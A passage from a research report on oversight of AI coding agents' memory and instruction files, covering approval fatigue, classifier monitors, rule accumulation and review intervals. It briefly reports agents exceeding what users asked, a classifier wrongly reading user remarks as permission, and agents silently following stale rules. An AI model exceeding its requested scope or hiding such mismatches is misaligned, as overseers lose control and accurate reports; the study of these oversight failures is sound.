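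The store changes only with the developer's approval. The developer then sees which entries the agent plans to use for the current request and how, and can add or remove some. While the agent works, it cites the entries it is following. Afterwards, a check in a separate copy of the conversation determines whether the agent obeyed the entries. In one example, an online shop's rule is to store prices in whole cents. The agent records a $12.50 order as 12.5 instead of 1250, and the check finds the violation even though the agent never cited the rule.

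### An experiment with 132 people

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues recruited 132 people online who had used AI coding tools and divided them into three groups of 44. One group used MemoSync. Another had automatic memory: the agent saved entries without review, but participants could read a summary or ask for changes. In the third, participants and the agent could both edit a shared plain text file. Everyone built parts of an apartment-rental site and a car-rental site, in two sessions each. The median time for the whole study was 131 minutes.

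After each session, participants saw every stored entry and rated from 1 to 5 how closely its content matched what they wanted the agent to keep. The researchers converted these ratings into percentages, which they call content alignment. Participants also rated how accurately they thought the agent remembered each entry, and the researchers compared this with what the agent had stored. A language model scored the finished websites against a fixed list of criteria.

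| Average per person | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content matched what the participant wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Participant knew what the agent had stored | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Score for the websites | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Times the participant checked the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Times the participant approved or changed something | 25.3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

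Automatic memory's score of 77.6% is better evidence about unrequested entries than the ChatGPT studies, because the researchers in this study asked participants what they wanted. Most of what the agent saved without review was close to that. The shared file did worst, even though participants could open and edit it at any time. It grew each session, and they lost track of what it contained.

MemoSync's lead in content over automatic memory is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers counted both content and scope, MemoSync still beat the shared file, 69.0% to 50.0%, but its lead over automatic memory wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.101). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two websites were too similar for scope to matter much. A rule carried over from apartments to cars rarely did any harm. A developer who moves between a bank's payment system and a personal blog would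 be a harder test of the scope labels.

The alignment measure also favours a system with write approval. Participants rated only stored entries, so useful entries that MemoSync never proposed, or that participants dismissed, couldn't lower the score. Participants had also approved the stored entries earlier the same day, so they were unlikely to dislike many of them.

The website scores don't have this problem, and MemoSync's lead there is large. But MemoSync was already ahead in the first session, when there were hardly any old entries to maintain. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing people which entries the agent was about to use, or from the checks afterwards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these parts. To isolate the effect of write approval, they would need to compare MemoSync with an otherwise identical version that saved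 entries without asking.

The other two groups' scores suggest that neither automatic memory nor the shared file added much. In trial runs, the same agent working alone with no accumulated memory had earned about half of the available points, though the comparison is rough because the trial runs weren't one of the experimental groups. In the last session, MemoSync's group improved by 3.8 percentage points relative to the average for each task, while the automatic-memory group fell by 9.3. This could be an early sign that unreviewed entries become a burden, but it is only one change between two sessions.

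MemoSync's users did more reviewing than the others but reported about the same workload. Each performed about 96 checks and changes, roughly one every 80 seconds of the study. Time spent on the tasks didn't differ significantly either. One likely reason is that MemoSync brought each decision to users, so they didn't have to look for it. Being paid and using a new tool for only a couple of hours may also have affected how participants rated the workload.

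### A week on real projects

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. Each had to use it for at least two hours, and received $50 and free use of the model. One, whose instruction file had grown past 2,000 lines, said the proposals helped manage the store. Another left the agent working on a task while writing a paper, and returned to find that it had ignored an entry, which the developer would have missed in the old way of working.

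In the second half of their activity, six of the nine developers let the agent run for longer stretches. Several said they had come to trust it more. Two developers didn't want to confirm the list of entries for simple instructions. A third, who had stated a naming preference, thought the software should simply save it. A fourth wanted the agent to repair errors found by the check without waiting for approval.

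The interviewed developers all wanted confirmation before every write, but after a week of it some users were asking for exceptions. These requests are reasonable, because someone who has just said "always use this style" has already consented and asking again adds nothing. To make exceptions, though, the software would have to identify which entries are simple enough to save without asking, and Zhang and colleagues say that current models tend to give every instruction the same priority.

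### Approvals that people stop reading

Permission prompts, which ask whether an agent may run a command or change a file, show how people treat routine approvals. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts in Claude Code. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention. The rate alone can't prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

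A better test is to slip in something a careful reader would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

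Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue would explain only part of the fall. Even so, if nearly nine in ten people approve an obviously dangerous command, few are likely to notice that a proposed memory entry is missing the words "while the strike lasts".

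Other studies have similar findings, though they are smaller or less direct. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For instance, a user asked to approve a setup script can't see from the prompt what the script will do. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

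Users also store permissions because they are tired of being asked. Clicking "don't ask again" creates a standing permission, though the user may have been thinking only about the command on the screen. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either done this for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half (49.5%) had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

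Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task and the time they had. The researchers therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who is short of time may approve the same action repeatedly without wanting it to become a rule.

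Writing the rules in advance may not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review and some wrote policies beforehand. The written policies blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the agent's task. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that got through.

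### Are memory entries more like commands or plans?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans come less often than commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted. A proposed memory entry is like a plan in that it describes the user's own wishes in plain language. That gives some hope for asking users to approve entries before they are stored, but none of these studies measured how often people reject entries in daily use, or whether they reject the right ones.

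Asking users about every entry would also mean many questions. In the ChatGPT conversations that produced memories, Dash and colleagues counted 22,971 user messages and 2,050 entries, which works out to roughly one question for every 11 messages. That is often enough to become a nuisance, especially when roughly three-quarters of the entries merely restate what the user said.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews ways to reduce permission prompts. Some products let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Other products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. A comparable design for memory would save session notes without asking, because they soon disappear, present lasting entries for approval in one short list,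 and ask separately about high-risk entries, such as refund rules.

*Options, Not Clicks* describes a system that limits "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as one folder or one company's email addresses, so people who click without reading grant less access. Of the 16 participants, 15 preferred it. A memory prompt could likewise default to the narrowest scope. Then, if someone at the retailer approved a memory without reading it, it would affect one employee's sessions and not the whole deliveries team.

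Software could also decide which entries to ask about, but it would have to recognise consent, and Anthropic's classifier has difficulty doing this. In an early test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user asked, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. The agents in Chen and colleagues' tests had a similar problem with ignored proposals.

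### Month six

The longest record of people reviewing agents' work concerns code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. It was 27.9% in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

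These reviewers may have been growing careless, or the agents may have been getting better. All four of the main agents were updated that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. They think carelessness is more likely, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also lead to fewer comments. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The changes also varied between reviewers, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% less.

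Seven months is far closer to real use than two hours, though many of these people reviewed only occasionally, and the median reviewer contributed just 17 reviews in all. By comparison, a developer who used MemoSync for four hours a day at the pace of the experiment would approve or change something about 6,000 times in six months. Zhang and colleagues' participants reported no extra workload after about 25 such decisions, but we can infer little from that about the workload of making thousands.

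A long trial could measure this directly. The researchers would occasionally add a faulty entry, such as a rule with a condition missing, to the list of proposals and count how many each user caught in the first week and in the sixth month. They would have to remove any missed entries before the agent acted on them. A comparison group would be asked only about entries with serious effects, to show whether people read more carefully when they are asked less often.

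The experiment also ended before any entries could age. Participants worked from fixed instructions and could still remember why they had approved each entry. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstration, MemoSync flags a note about a PayPal test account as possibly stale, and the developer keeps it because the project still uses that account. That decision is easy for someone who worked with the account last week, but six months later the developer may not remember what the account was for.

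## Can a reviewer tell which old rules are still needed?

A developer who has forgotten why an entry exists can keep it, delete it or try to find out why it was added. Keeping it takes no effort, while deleting it may bring back the problem it was preventing, perhaps weeks later and in a form nobody connects with the deletion. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* that instruction files keep getting longer because people face this choice at every edit and usually leave the old rules alone.

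### How instruction files grow

Chakrabarti traced rules through the public histories of 1,867 GitHub repositories. A program split each version of an instruction file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, even if the wording had changed slightly. In a hand-checked sample, all the program's matches were correct, and it found 93% of the true matches. This produced 247,694 lifetimes, each running from the commit that added an instruction to the commit that removed it, or to the end of the record if it was never removed.

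On average, the number of instructions in a file rose by 226% over its recorded history, enough to take a file from 12 instructions to 39. The median file ended with 39, and one in ten ended with 131 or more. Excluding complete rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit. Among repositories with several recorded versions, 64% gained instructions and 27% lost them.

Maintainers made 67.2% of all removals in wholesale rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. The typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. In 52 files with a long enough history, the median instruction count fell by 73% at the first rewrite, then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. But ten commits later it was still 61% below its level before the rewrite. Maintainers mentioned that the file had grown too long in 5% of 1,018 titles they gave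 these commits, and never mentioned that it had stopped working.

Two other studies also found more adding than deleting. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 66 of 100 sampled later edits added instructions, and recorded only 19 deletions. Chakrabarti took the list of repositories from that study, so the two results aren't independent. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,297 added headings and 1,099 removed ones in 448 files. Additions outnumbered removals in all 16 subject categories, including build commands and security.

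Developers of coding agents prune the agents' built-in instructions much more than people prune project instruction files. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compared 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that developers had added 306,176 characters of built-in instructions and removed 263,685. Saved skills also grow slowly. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that skills with more than one version gained a median of 18 words. Steady growth is therefore particular to project instruction files, and people can avoid it.

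Organisations accumulated written rules long before AI agents existed. Chakrabarti recounts that in 1993 Zhou treated rule changes as chance events whose rate depends on a rule's age. In 1998 Schulz found that organisations create rules more slowly as existing ones increase in number. March, Schulz and Zhou combined this work in *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000).

Instruction files do not seem to show the slowdown in rule-making that Schulz found. In Chakrabarti's data, a file with twice as many instructions receives about 10% more additions per commit. One likely reason is that people have to draft and agree on a new staff policy, whereas a developer or an agent can add a line to an instruction file in seconds.

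### Why forgetting would leave most rules in place

Chakrabarti assumes that a maintainer deletes a rule only if the reason for it is still recoverable and the rule turns out to be surplus, meaning that the agent would do just as well without it. For a rule of age a, counted in commits to the file, this gives:

h(a) = ρ(a) × s(a)

Here h(a) is the chance that someone deletes the rule at that commit, given that it has survived until then, ρ(a) is the chance that its reason is still recoverable, and s(a) is the chance that the rule is surplus. If maintainers could recover half of the reasons and 10% of the rules were surplus, they would delete 5% of the rules at each commit.

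The model also assumes that the chance of recovering a reason, ρ(a), falls by the same proportion with each commit: ρ(a) = e^(−ba). Chakrabarti's best estimate of b is 0.222, which means the chance drops by about 20% per commit and halves every 3.1 commits. The estimate of s is 0.072. These two estimates give the following figures.

| Commits since someone added the rule | Reason still recoverable | Chance of deletion at that commit | Share of rules still in the file |
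|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 | 41% | 3.0% | 84% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 75% |

The last column levels off because the chance of deletion shrinks too fast for most rules ever to be deleted. The chances at successive commits are 5.8%, 4.6%, 3.7% and so on, each about 0.8 times the one before, so they sum to about 5.8% / (1 − 0.8) = 29%. A rule's chance of ever being deleted can't exceed this sum, so at least 71% of rules are never deleted. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit gives the exact share, 74.5%.

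If maintainers add five rules per commit, they will have added 200 after 40 commits, and about 149 of those will never be deleted individually. After 400 commits, that number would be about 1,490. If each rule instead had a 3% chance of deletion at every commit, regardless of its age, every rule would eventually be deleted and the file would level off at about 167 rules.

No maintainer would let a file reach 1,490 rules. The calculation leaves out wholesale rewrites, which remove most rules in practice. It also assumes that the chance of deletion keeps falling at the same pace for rules older than those in the data. Chakrabarti tried a formula in which this chance falls more slowly, so that every rule is eventually deleted, but it fitted the data much worse.

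### What it costs to test a deletion

When the reason for a rule is lost, a maintainer can still run the agent with and without the rule and compare the results. To be sure of finding the smallest file that works equally well, the maintainer would have to test every combination of rules. A file with 39 rules has 2^39 combinations, or about 550 billion.

Testing the removal of one rule at a time takes only 39 comparisons, but it gives wrong results for rules that duplicate each other. If a file contains "Run the tests before you commit" and "Never commit code that fails a test", removing either one changes nothing, because the other still stops the agent from committing code that fails. A maintainer who then deletes both as unnecessary will start to see broken code.

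The maintainer can avoid this by deleting one rule, leaving it out if nothing gets worse, and testing the next removal on the shortened file. Once one of the duplicates has gone, the test shows that the other is needed. One pass still takes 39 comparisons. It may not find the smallest file, since deleting one broad rule early can mean keeping two narrow ones in its place, but a review only has to remove enough rules to make the rest readable, without losing any that matter.

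A few surplus rules also do limited harm. In *TellOnce* (2026), giving coding agents only the learned rules relevant to a task, instead of all of them, cut violations of users' preferences by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Teams can get some of that benefit without deleting any rules, because Claude Code lets them attach a rule to certain files and loads it only when it works on those files.

Running 39 comparisons is still a lot of work, because agents don't behave the same way each time. To have a good chance of noticing that deleting a rule raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%, a maintainer needs roughly 430 runs with the rule and 430 without it. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whole instruction files in three Python repositories and found no effect on whether agents' code was correct. However, the test was too small to rule out effects of less than 10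 to 15 percentage points.

Deleting a rule can also affect things the rule doesn't cover. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), language models wrote network software from a specification whose seven rules guarded against nine attacks. Removing one rule let the attacks it covered succeed in 4 of 76 runs, up from none in 84. An attack covered by a different rule also succeeded more often, in 6 of 39 runs, up from 3 of 42. The second increase is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason to test more than what the deleted rule covered.

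Testing old rules carefully takes many runs. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) compares what Claude did when each of three stale lines from real projects was left alone, corrected or removed. The comparison took 732 runs, an average of 244 per line. At that rate, testing a file with 39 rules would take about 9,500 runs.

One of the lines came from pyflow, a program that analyses Python code. In July 2026 its developers moved a group of tests to another folder, but the instruction file still gave the old command. The researchers planted small bugs in the code and asked agents to fix them. With the stale line, agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs, but they fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs with either version of the file. A reviewer who counted only fixed bugs would have concluded that the line made no difference.

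Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically made 7.8 tool calls with the stale line, 5.8 with the corrected line and 7.8 with no line. In 19 of its 40 runs with the stale line, its first check after the repair ran no tests, and the software reported this as a success. The difference in tool calls suggests that correcting the line would have saved two calls in a typical run, while deleting it would have saved none. This is tentative, because the difference is no longer statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons they made.

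A reviewer who finds a wrong rule should therefore ask what it was for before removing it. On another project, aghub, Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted a line that pointed to an old folder, but agents still guessed that folder in 20 of 80 runs and stopped only when the line was corrected instead.

Agents are unlikely to raise the problem themselves. In the 133 runs where they followed a stale line, they mentioned the mismatch to the user 21 times, and they never edited the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. They had only been asked to fix a bug, so they might do better if they were also asked to maintain the file.

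Leaving a stale rule in place can do more damage when the rule concerns how to write code, because no error alerts the agent. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gave agents files that contradicted the existing code, and Codex followed the file in 93.9% of its choices. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code priority raised the share of runs that passed the project's tests from 89.4% to 100%. Adding that sentence takes much less work than testing every rule, but it would also override any rule that a team wrote to change its old code.

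### Do old rules survive because they are useful?

The chance that someone deletes a rule falls as the rule ages. Forgetting could explain this, but so could maintainers removing the bad rules early and keeping the good ones.

Suppose a quarter of new rules are mistakes, and at each commit maintainers spot a fifth of the mistakes still in the file. They forget nothing and never delete a good rule. A rule then has a 5.0% chance of deletion at its first commit and a 0.9% chance at its tenth, and 75% of rules are never deleted. The corresponding figures in Chakrabarti's model are 5.8%, 0.8% and 74.5%. The two curves are nearly the same, but in the supposed case every rule that remains after a long time is worth keeping.

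The data can't easily separate ρ from s, because maintainers' deletions reveal only their product. Chakrabarti attributes the decline to people's fading knowledge of the reasons for the rules (ρ), but a fall in the share of surplus rules among those still in the file (s) would look the same.

Chakrabarti compares forgetting with four rival explanations:

- If rules went out of date and people noticed, the chance of deletion would rise with age. It falls.
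- If projects moved on to other concerns, old rules would lose their relevance and the chance would again rise.
- If maintainers had a fixed amount of time for pruning, the number of deletions wouldn't depend on the file's length. In fact, a file with twice as many rules has about 67% more deletions, and the chance of deletion still falls with age among files of similar size.
- If rules differed in quality and the poor ones went first, a formula for such a mixture should fit the data. In the main analysis it fits worse than assuming that the chance never changes.

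The evidence against the first two is weaker than it looks, because a stale rule that nobody notices doesn't raise the deletion rate. The three stale lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied survived 2, 4 and 13 later edits of their files. The researchers were looking for uncorrected lines, so these cases don't show how common such neglect is, only that a stale rule can survive many edits.

The result on rule quality matters most here, but it depends on the method. In a second analysis, which combined the repositories differently, the mixture formula scored 0.54 and geometric forgetting scored 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit. Those scores are much closer than in the first analysis. A separate check found that differences between files explain only 4.8% of the decline, but it didn't test for differences between the rules within a file. Chakrabarti acknowledges in an appendix that those differences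 alone could produce a declining curve.

The speed of the decline is another reason for doubt. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that the median gap between edits to a CLAUDE.md file is about a day, so 3.1 commits may be only a few days. People rarely forget that quickly why they wrote something. The researchers also found that deletions tended to come soon after the previous edit, with a median gap of 17 hours for single lines, and interpreted this as local tidying. That looks more like people correcting recent mistakes than forgetting. Forgetting within days is more plausible when an agent maintains the file, because it may begin each session with no record of why it added a rule.

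The best evidence for forgetting is that maintainers delete rules they wrote themselves 1.33 times as often as other people do. The ratio is 1.16 when the comparison is with neighbouring rules in the same part of the file at the same commit. The model would predict this because authors know their own reasons, but they may also just feel freer to remove their own lines.

Both processes are probably at work, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Taken literally, Chakrabarti's own estimate of 7.2% would mean that only about 11 of the 149 remaining rules are surplus. The number could be higher, because maintainers may leave in rules they know are surplus. A reviewer can't use the 74.5% to work out how much of the file could go, because it only measures what people leave in. A rule's age is therefore poor evidence for either keeping or deleting it.

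### Recording the reason

If reviewers struggle to judge old rules because the reasons for them are lost, writing those reasons down should help. Chakrabarti tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "write exactly four paragraphs" or "use no commas". Chakrabarti hid the instructions from language models and had the models rediscover them.

In each round, one model carried out a task, such as writing a haiku, using the current list of rules. A program checked the result against two of the hidden requirements and returned a vague complaint if the result failed, for example that the word count was off. A second model, the maintainer, then added or deleted rules. It remembered nothing from earlier rounds. In some groups, it could attach a comment to each rule, and later maintainers would read these comments but the working model would not.

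The longest test had 184 sets of requirements and ran for 51 rounds. Surplus here means how far the number of items in the final list exceeded the number of original instructions.

| What maintainers could read | Rules at the end | Surplus | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Rules with generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Rules with recorded reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

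Recorded reasons helped maintainers avoid surplus rules and keep the list about as short as the original, without any loss of performance. They didn't help maintainers find the missing rules. The original instructions met 85.6% of the requirements, so maintainers in all three groups failed to learn much of what they needed.

A shorter test of 15 rounds included more control groups. When maintainers wrote comments that their successors couldn't read, more than half of the benefit disappeared. When they read comments from unrelated tasks, their lists became just as short, but they met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements than with their own comments. The irrelevant comments apparently led them to delete rules they needed, so a short file doesn't prove that it has been maintained well.

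The successful comments followed a template that recorded the failure that prompted the rule, a guess at the underlying requirement, the result that would disprove that guess, and the guesses earlier maintainers had ruled out. When maintainers wrote free-form notes instead, 99.4% of the reduction in size disappeared. This result comes from a single run on 64 sets of requirements, and Chakrabarti chose the template after trying several others on the same kind of task, so it may suit this test better than ordinary work.

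More capable maintainers accumulated more rules. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended 15 rounds with 68% more rules than the original, while Claude Opus 5 had 572% more. Comments cut Opus 5's surplus by 351 percentage points and helped it meet more requirements, but it still had about three times as many rules as the original.

The hidden requirements never changed during these tests, so a rule could be a wrong guess or a duplicate, but it couldn't go stale. The comments mainly kept maintainers from repeating guesses that had already failed. A reviewer of an old file instead has to decide whether a reason that was once good still holds. A recorded reason probably helps with that too, but these experiments don't test it.

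### Eleven real files

Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 instruction files that their maintainers had later completely rewritten. A model read each project's history up to the rewrite and wrote down a reason for every instruction. Another model then pruned the old file, once with those reasons and once without. Agents used each version of the file on 37 tasks from the projects' later work, and two judging models marked which applicable rules the agents had followed.

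| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Applicable rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the maintainers' rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Old file, pruned without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Old file, pruned with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Pruning with reasons did better than the maintainers' rewrite by 6.7 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It removed 17% of the instructions and did better than the untouched old file by only 2.1 points. The test covered 11 files and a single round of pruning.

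The judges marked only rules that also appeared in the rewritten file, so the score wouldn't show the loss if pruning removed a useful rule that the maintainers had also dropped. The rewrite's low score is puzzling because the rewritten file contained every rule the judges marked. The rewrite may have removed neighbouring instructions that helped agents apply the remaining rules, or the low score may be due to chance. Pruning without reasons removed only about seven instructions per file but appeared to do as much harm as the maintainers' removal of 84.

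The reasons in this test came from old commits and documents, not from maintainers' memories. A forgotten reason may therefore still be recoverable from the project's history, if someone wrote it down at the time. *Hidden in Plain Sight* traced changes to the built-in instructions of four agents with public code back to 496 pull requests and single commits. Of these, 90% stated some reason, but only 48% explained the change to the instructions themselves. The rest of those that stated a reason explained only the accompanying software change. Among commits made without a pull request, 38% gave no reason.

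Two estimates suggest that most rules in the instruction files don't come with a reason. Chakrabarti found a phrase such as "because" or "so that" in 0.9% of instructions, whereas Zarzycki's estimate implies that about a quarter of directives include a reason. Chakrabarti's keyword search looked only within single instructions, so it missed reasons given in other words or in a nearby sentence.

Chakrabarti found that, after allowing for file size and age, maintainers completely rewrote files with such a phrase about a third less often than files without one. The reasons may have helped maintainers prune, or careful teams may both explain their rules and keep their files in order.

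### Deleting a rule when the reason is gone

A rationale has to be specific enough for a later reader to check. Suppose the retailer has the rule "Don't give customers a delivery date". The note "dates cause complaints" would sound just as true in three years, whether or not the rule was still needed. A more useful note would record that on 4 May the agent promised Tuesday delivery based on the courier's estimate, that the parcel came on Friday, and that the rule can go once the courier supplies confirmed dates. The head of customer service can check that condition without having been there in May.

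Such notes should be hidden from the agent. When Chakrabarti let the working model read the comments too, the final lists had a surplus of 28.5% instead of roughly zero, and no more requirements were met. In CLAUDE.md, the notes can go in the comments that Claude Code strips out, although Anthropic notes that the model will see these comments if it opens the file directly.

Shanto and colleagues found that the median instruction file has a single recorded contributor. So in many projects, a reviewer who finds a rule without a note has only one obvious person to ask, and no obvious person if that contributor has left.

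Software can narrow the search. Anthropic offers a command that has Claude look for instructions written for older models, references to missing files or commands, and contradictions between files. Claude proposes edits but makes none until the user agrees. Such a check could catch pyflow's old test command, because the folder no longer exists, but not a rule like Illingworth's.

If a reviewer can't find the reason for a rule and a proper test would take too many resources, they can delete the rule provisionally, keep a copy and watch for the problem to return. Maintainers already do something similar by accident. In Chakrabarti's data, about 60% of new instructions that repeated one previously in the file restored something a rewrite had removed. If the problem returns, the reviewer can restore the rule and record the reason for it.

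Trial deletion works well for rules whose absence is quickly noticed and does little damage, such as a preferred way of naming files. It is a bad way to learn what a safety rule was for. If a rule prevents a serious mistake in one session out of 1,000, there is a 74% chance that the mistake won't occur in 300 sessions without the rule. A reviewer could easily conclude that the rule was unnecessary.

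Chakrabarti warns that automated deletion based on recorded reasons will sometimes remove rules whose reasons were real, and therefore advises organisations to keep a person involved in every deletion and to exclude safety rules from automatic pruning. At the retailer, the rule that the agent must check a caller's identity may go for years without visibly preventing a fraud, so its owners should decide whether to keep it by how much harm a single failure would do.

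## How often: fixed dates, expiry and review after a change

Published advice on how often to review an agent's stored entries ranges from every few weeks to every three months. Anthropic recommends reviewing them "periodically" but doesn't specify an interval.

In *Audit your Agent files*, Osmani (2026), who maintains a published set of agent skills, describes running Claude Code's built-in check-up every few weeks and reviewing memory separately. Osmani argues that models improve, agent software gains features and code changes, while old instructions remain unchanged. Osmani also mentions official guidance to delete instruction files and skills every couple of months and rebuild only what matters. Many people hesitate because they fear that quality will drop and have no quick way to restore what they deleted.

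Other developers recommend different intervals. Faure's *Memory code audit* recommends a biweekly reading of all the memory files together, based on a project that grew to 91,000 lines of code in 29 days. MCP Directory's *Keep CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md from lying to your agent* recommends a monthly review in which every rule has a date and a one-line reason, and people delete any rule whose reason no longer holds. The monthly interval comes from a Reddit comment. The guide also suggests deleting any rule that nobody has had to correct the agent on for three months. This is a poor test, because a rule that works also prevents corrections.

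*The Agent Memory Audit*, a checklist for teams that use Codex, recommends a review every quarter, partly to fit planning cycles. The other reason is that 90 days is a month past Codex's limit for unused memories, which the checklist gives as 60 days, so a review then would catch entries that had only just survived. But OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives the default limit as 30 days since last use, so an entry that the agent uses every week never comes near it. The checklist also estimates that an audit takes less than an hour. That is enough time for 60 entries at one minute each, and the checklist is meant for hundreds, so most of the audit consists of searching for warning signs such as old version numbers.

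These are all personal habits or advice. None of their authors measured how many bad entries a longer or shorter interval would have caught.

### What a shorter interval buys

A simple calculation can show what the choice of interval depends on. Suppose that someone reviews the store every T weeks and that each review catches a given bad entry with probability d. If entries go bad at random times, a bad entry waits half an interval, T/2, for its first review. It then survives an average of 1/d − 1 reviews, each of which adds another T weeks:

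Mean life = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

In a hypothetical example, 50 sessions a week load a store of 400 entries. Each review catches 80% of the bad entries, and checking each entry takes a minute.

| Review every | Mean life of a bad entry | Sessions it reaches | Reading time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 150 | 87 hours |
| 13 weeks | 9.75 weeks | About 488 | 27 hours |

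The shorter interval takes 60 more hours of reading a year and prevents about 338 affected sessions for each bad entry. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many entries go bad and how much harm each does. If a bad entry wastes one minute per session, the extra reading saves as much time as it takes when about 11 entries a year go bad. At ten minutes per session, that number falls to just over one.

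To find the best interval, let R be the minutes one review takes, n the number of entries that go bad each year, s the sessions per week and c the minutes lost in each affected session. The yearly cost in minutes is the reading time plus the harm:

52R/T + n × s × c × T(1/d − 1/2)

The cost is lowest when T = √(52R / (n × s × c × (1/d − 1/2))). For the same store, the formula gives these intervals.

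| Entries that go bad each year | 6 seconds lost per session | 1 minute lost | 10 minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 weeks | 14 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 12 | 21 weeks | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |

Because of the square root, four times as much harm only halves the best interval. Still, the table runs from two weeks to most of a year for a single store, so Osmani's few weeks and the quarterly checklist could both be right for different teams. The table also suggests that a team should review some entries more often than others, since a wrong refund rule does far more harm than a wrong preference for short drafts.

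The result depends heavily on d, which is an assumption here. A reviewer who misses a fault once may miss it every time. If each review had only a 10% chance of catching a rule like Illingworth's, the rule would last 38 weeks on average under four-weekly reviews and more than two years under quarterly ones. Reviewers may also become careless when reviews are frequent, as people do when they see too many approval requests. If each four-weekly review caught fewer than about 34% of bad entries, those entries would stay in place longer on average than under quarterly reviews that each caught 80%.

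According to Xu and Wu in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, a skill file at the software company Supabase listed React 18 as a dashboard's version for 13 days after the developers had moved it to React 19. In the Codex repository, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed stayed in the agents' instruction file for 24 days. Those times are close to the three-week average for a four-weekly review. But Xu and Wu could only time errors that somebody had fixed, and many files get little attention. They cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit, though some of those files may have been new or still correct.

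### What expiry removes and what it keeps

An expiry date works even if everyone forgets to review the entry. GitHub (2026) launched Copilot's memory in January with a 28-day limit on every entry. GitHub says Copilot now deletes an entry after 28 days without use, and may restart the count each time it successfully validates and uses the entry.

Developers can also set expiry periods in some products. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets them choose how long an agent keeps summaries of past sessions. OpenSearch, an open-source search program with a memory feature for agents, lets them set a different period for each type of memory and exempt particular entries by pinning them.

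| Product | What happens to old entries |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Deleted after 28 days without use |
| Codex | Left out of consolidation after 30 days without use; users can choose 0 to 365 |
| AWS agents | Session summaries kept for the period the developer chooses, up to 365 days |
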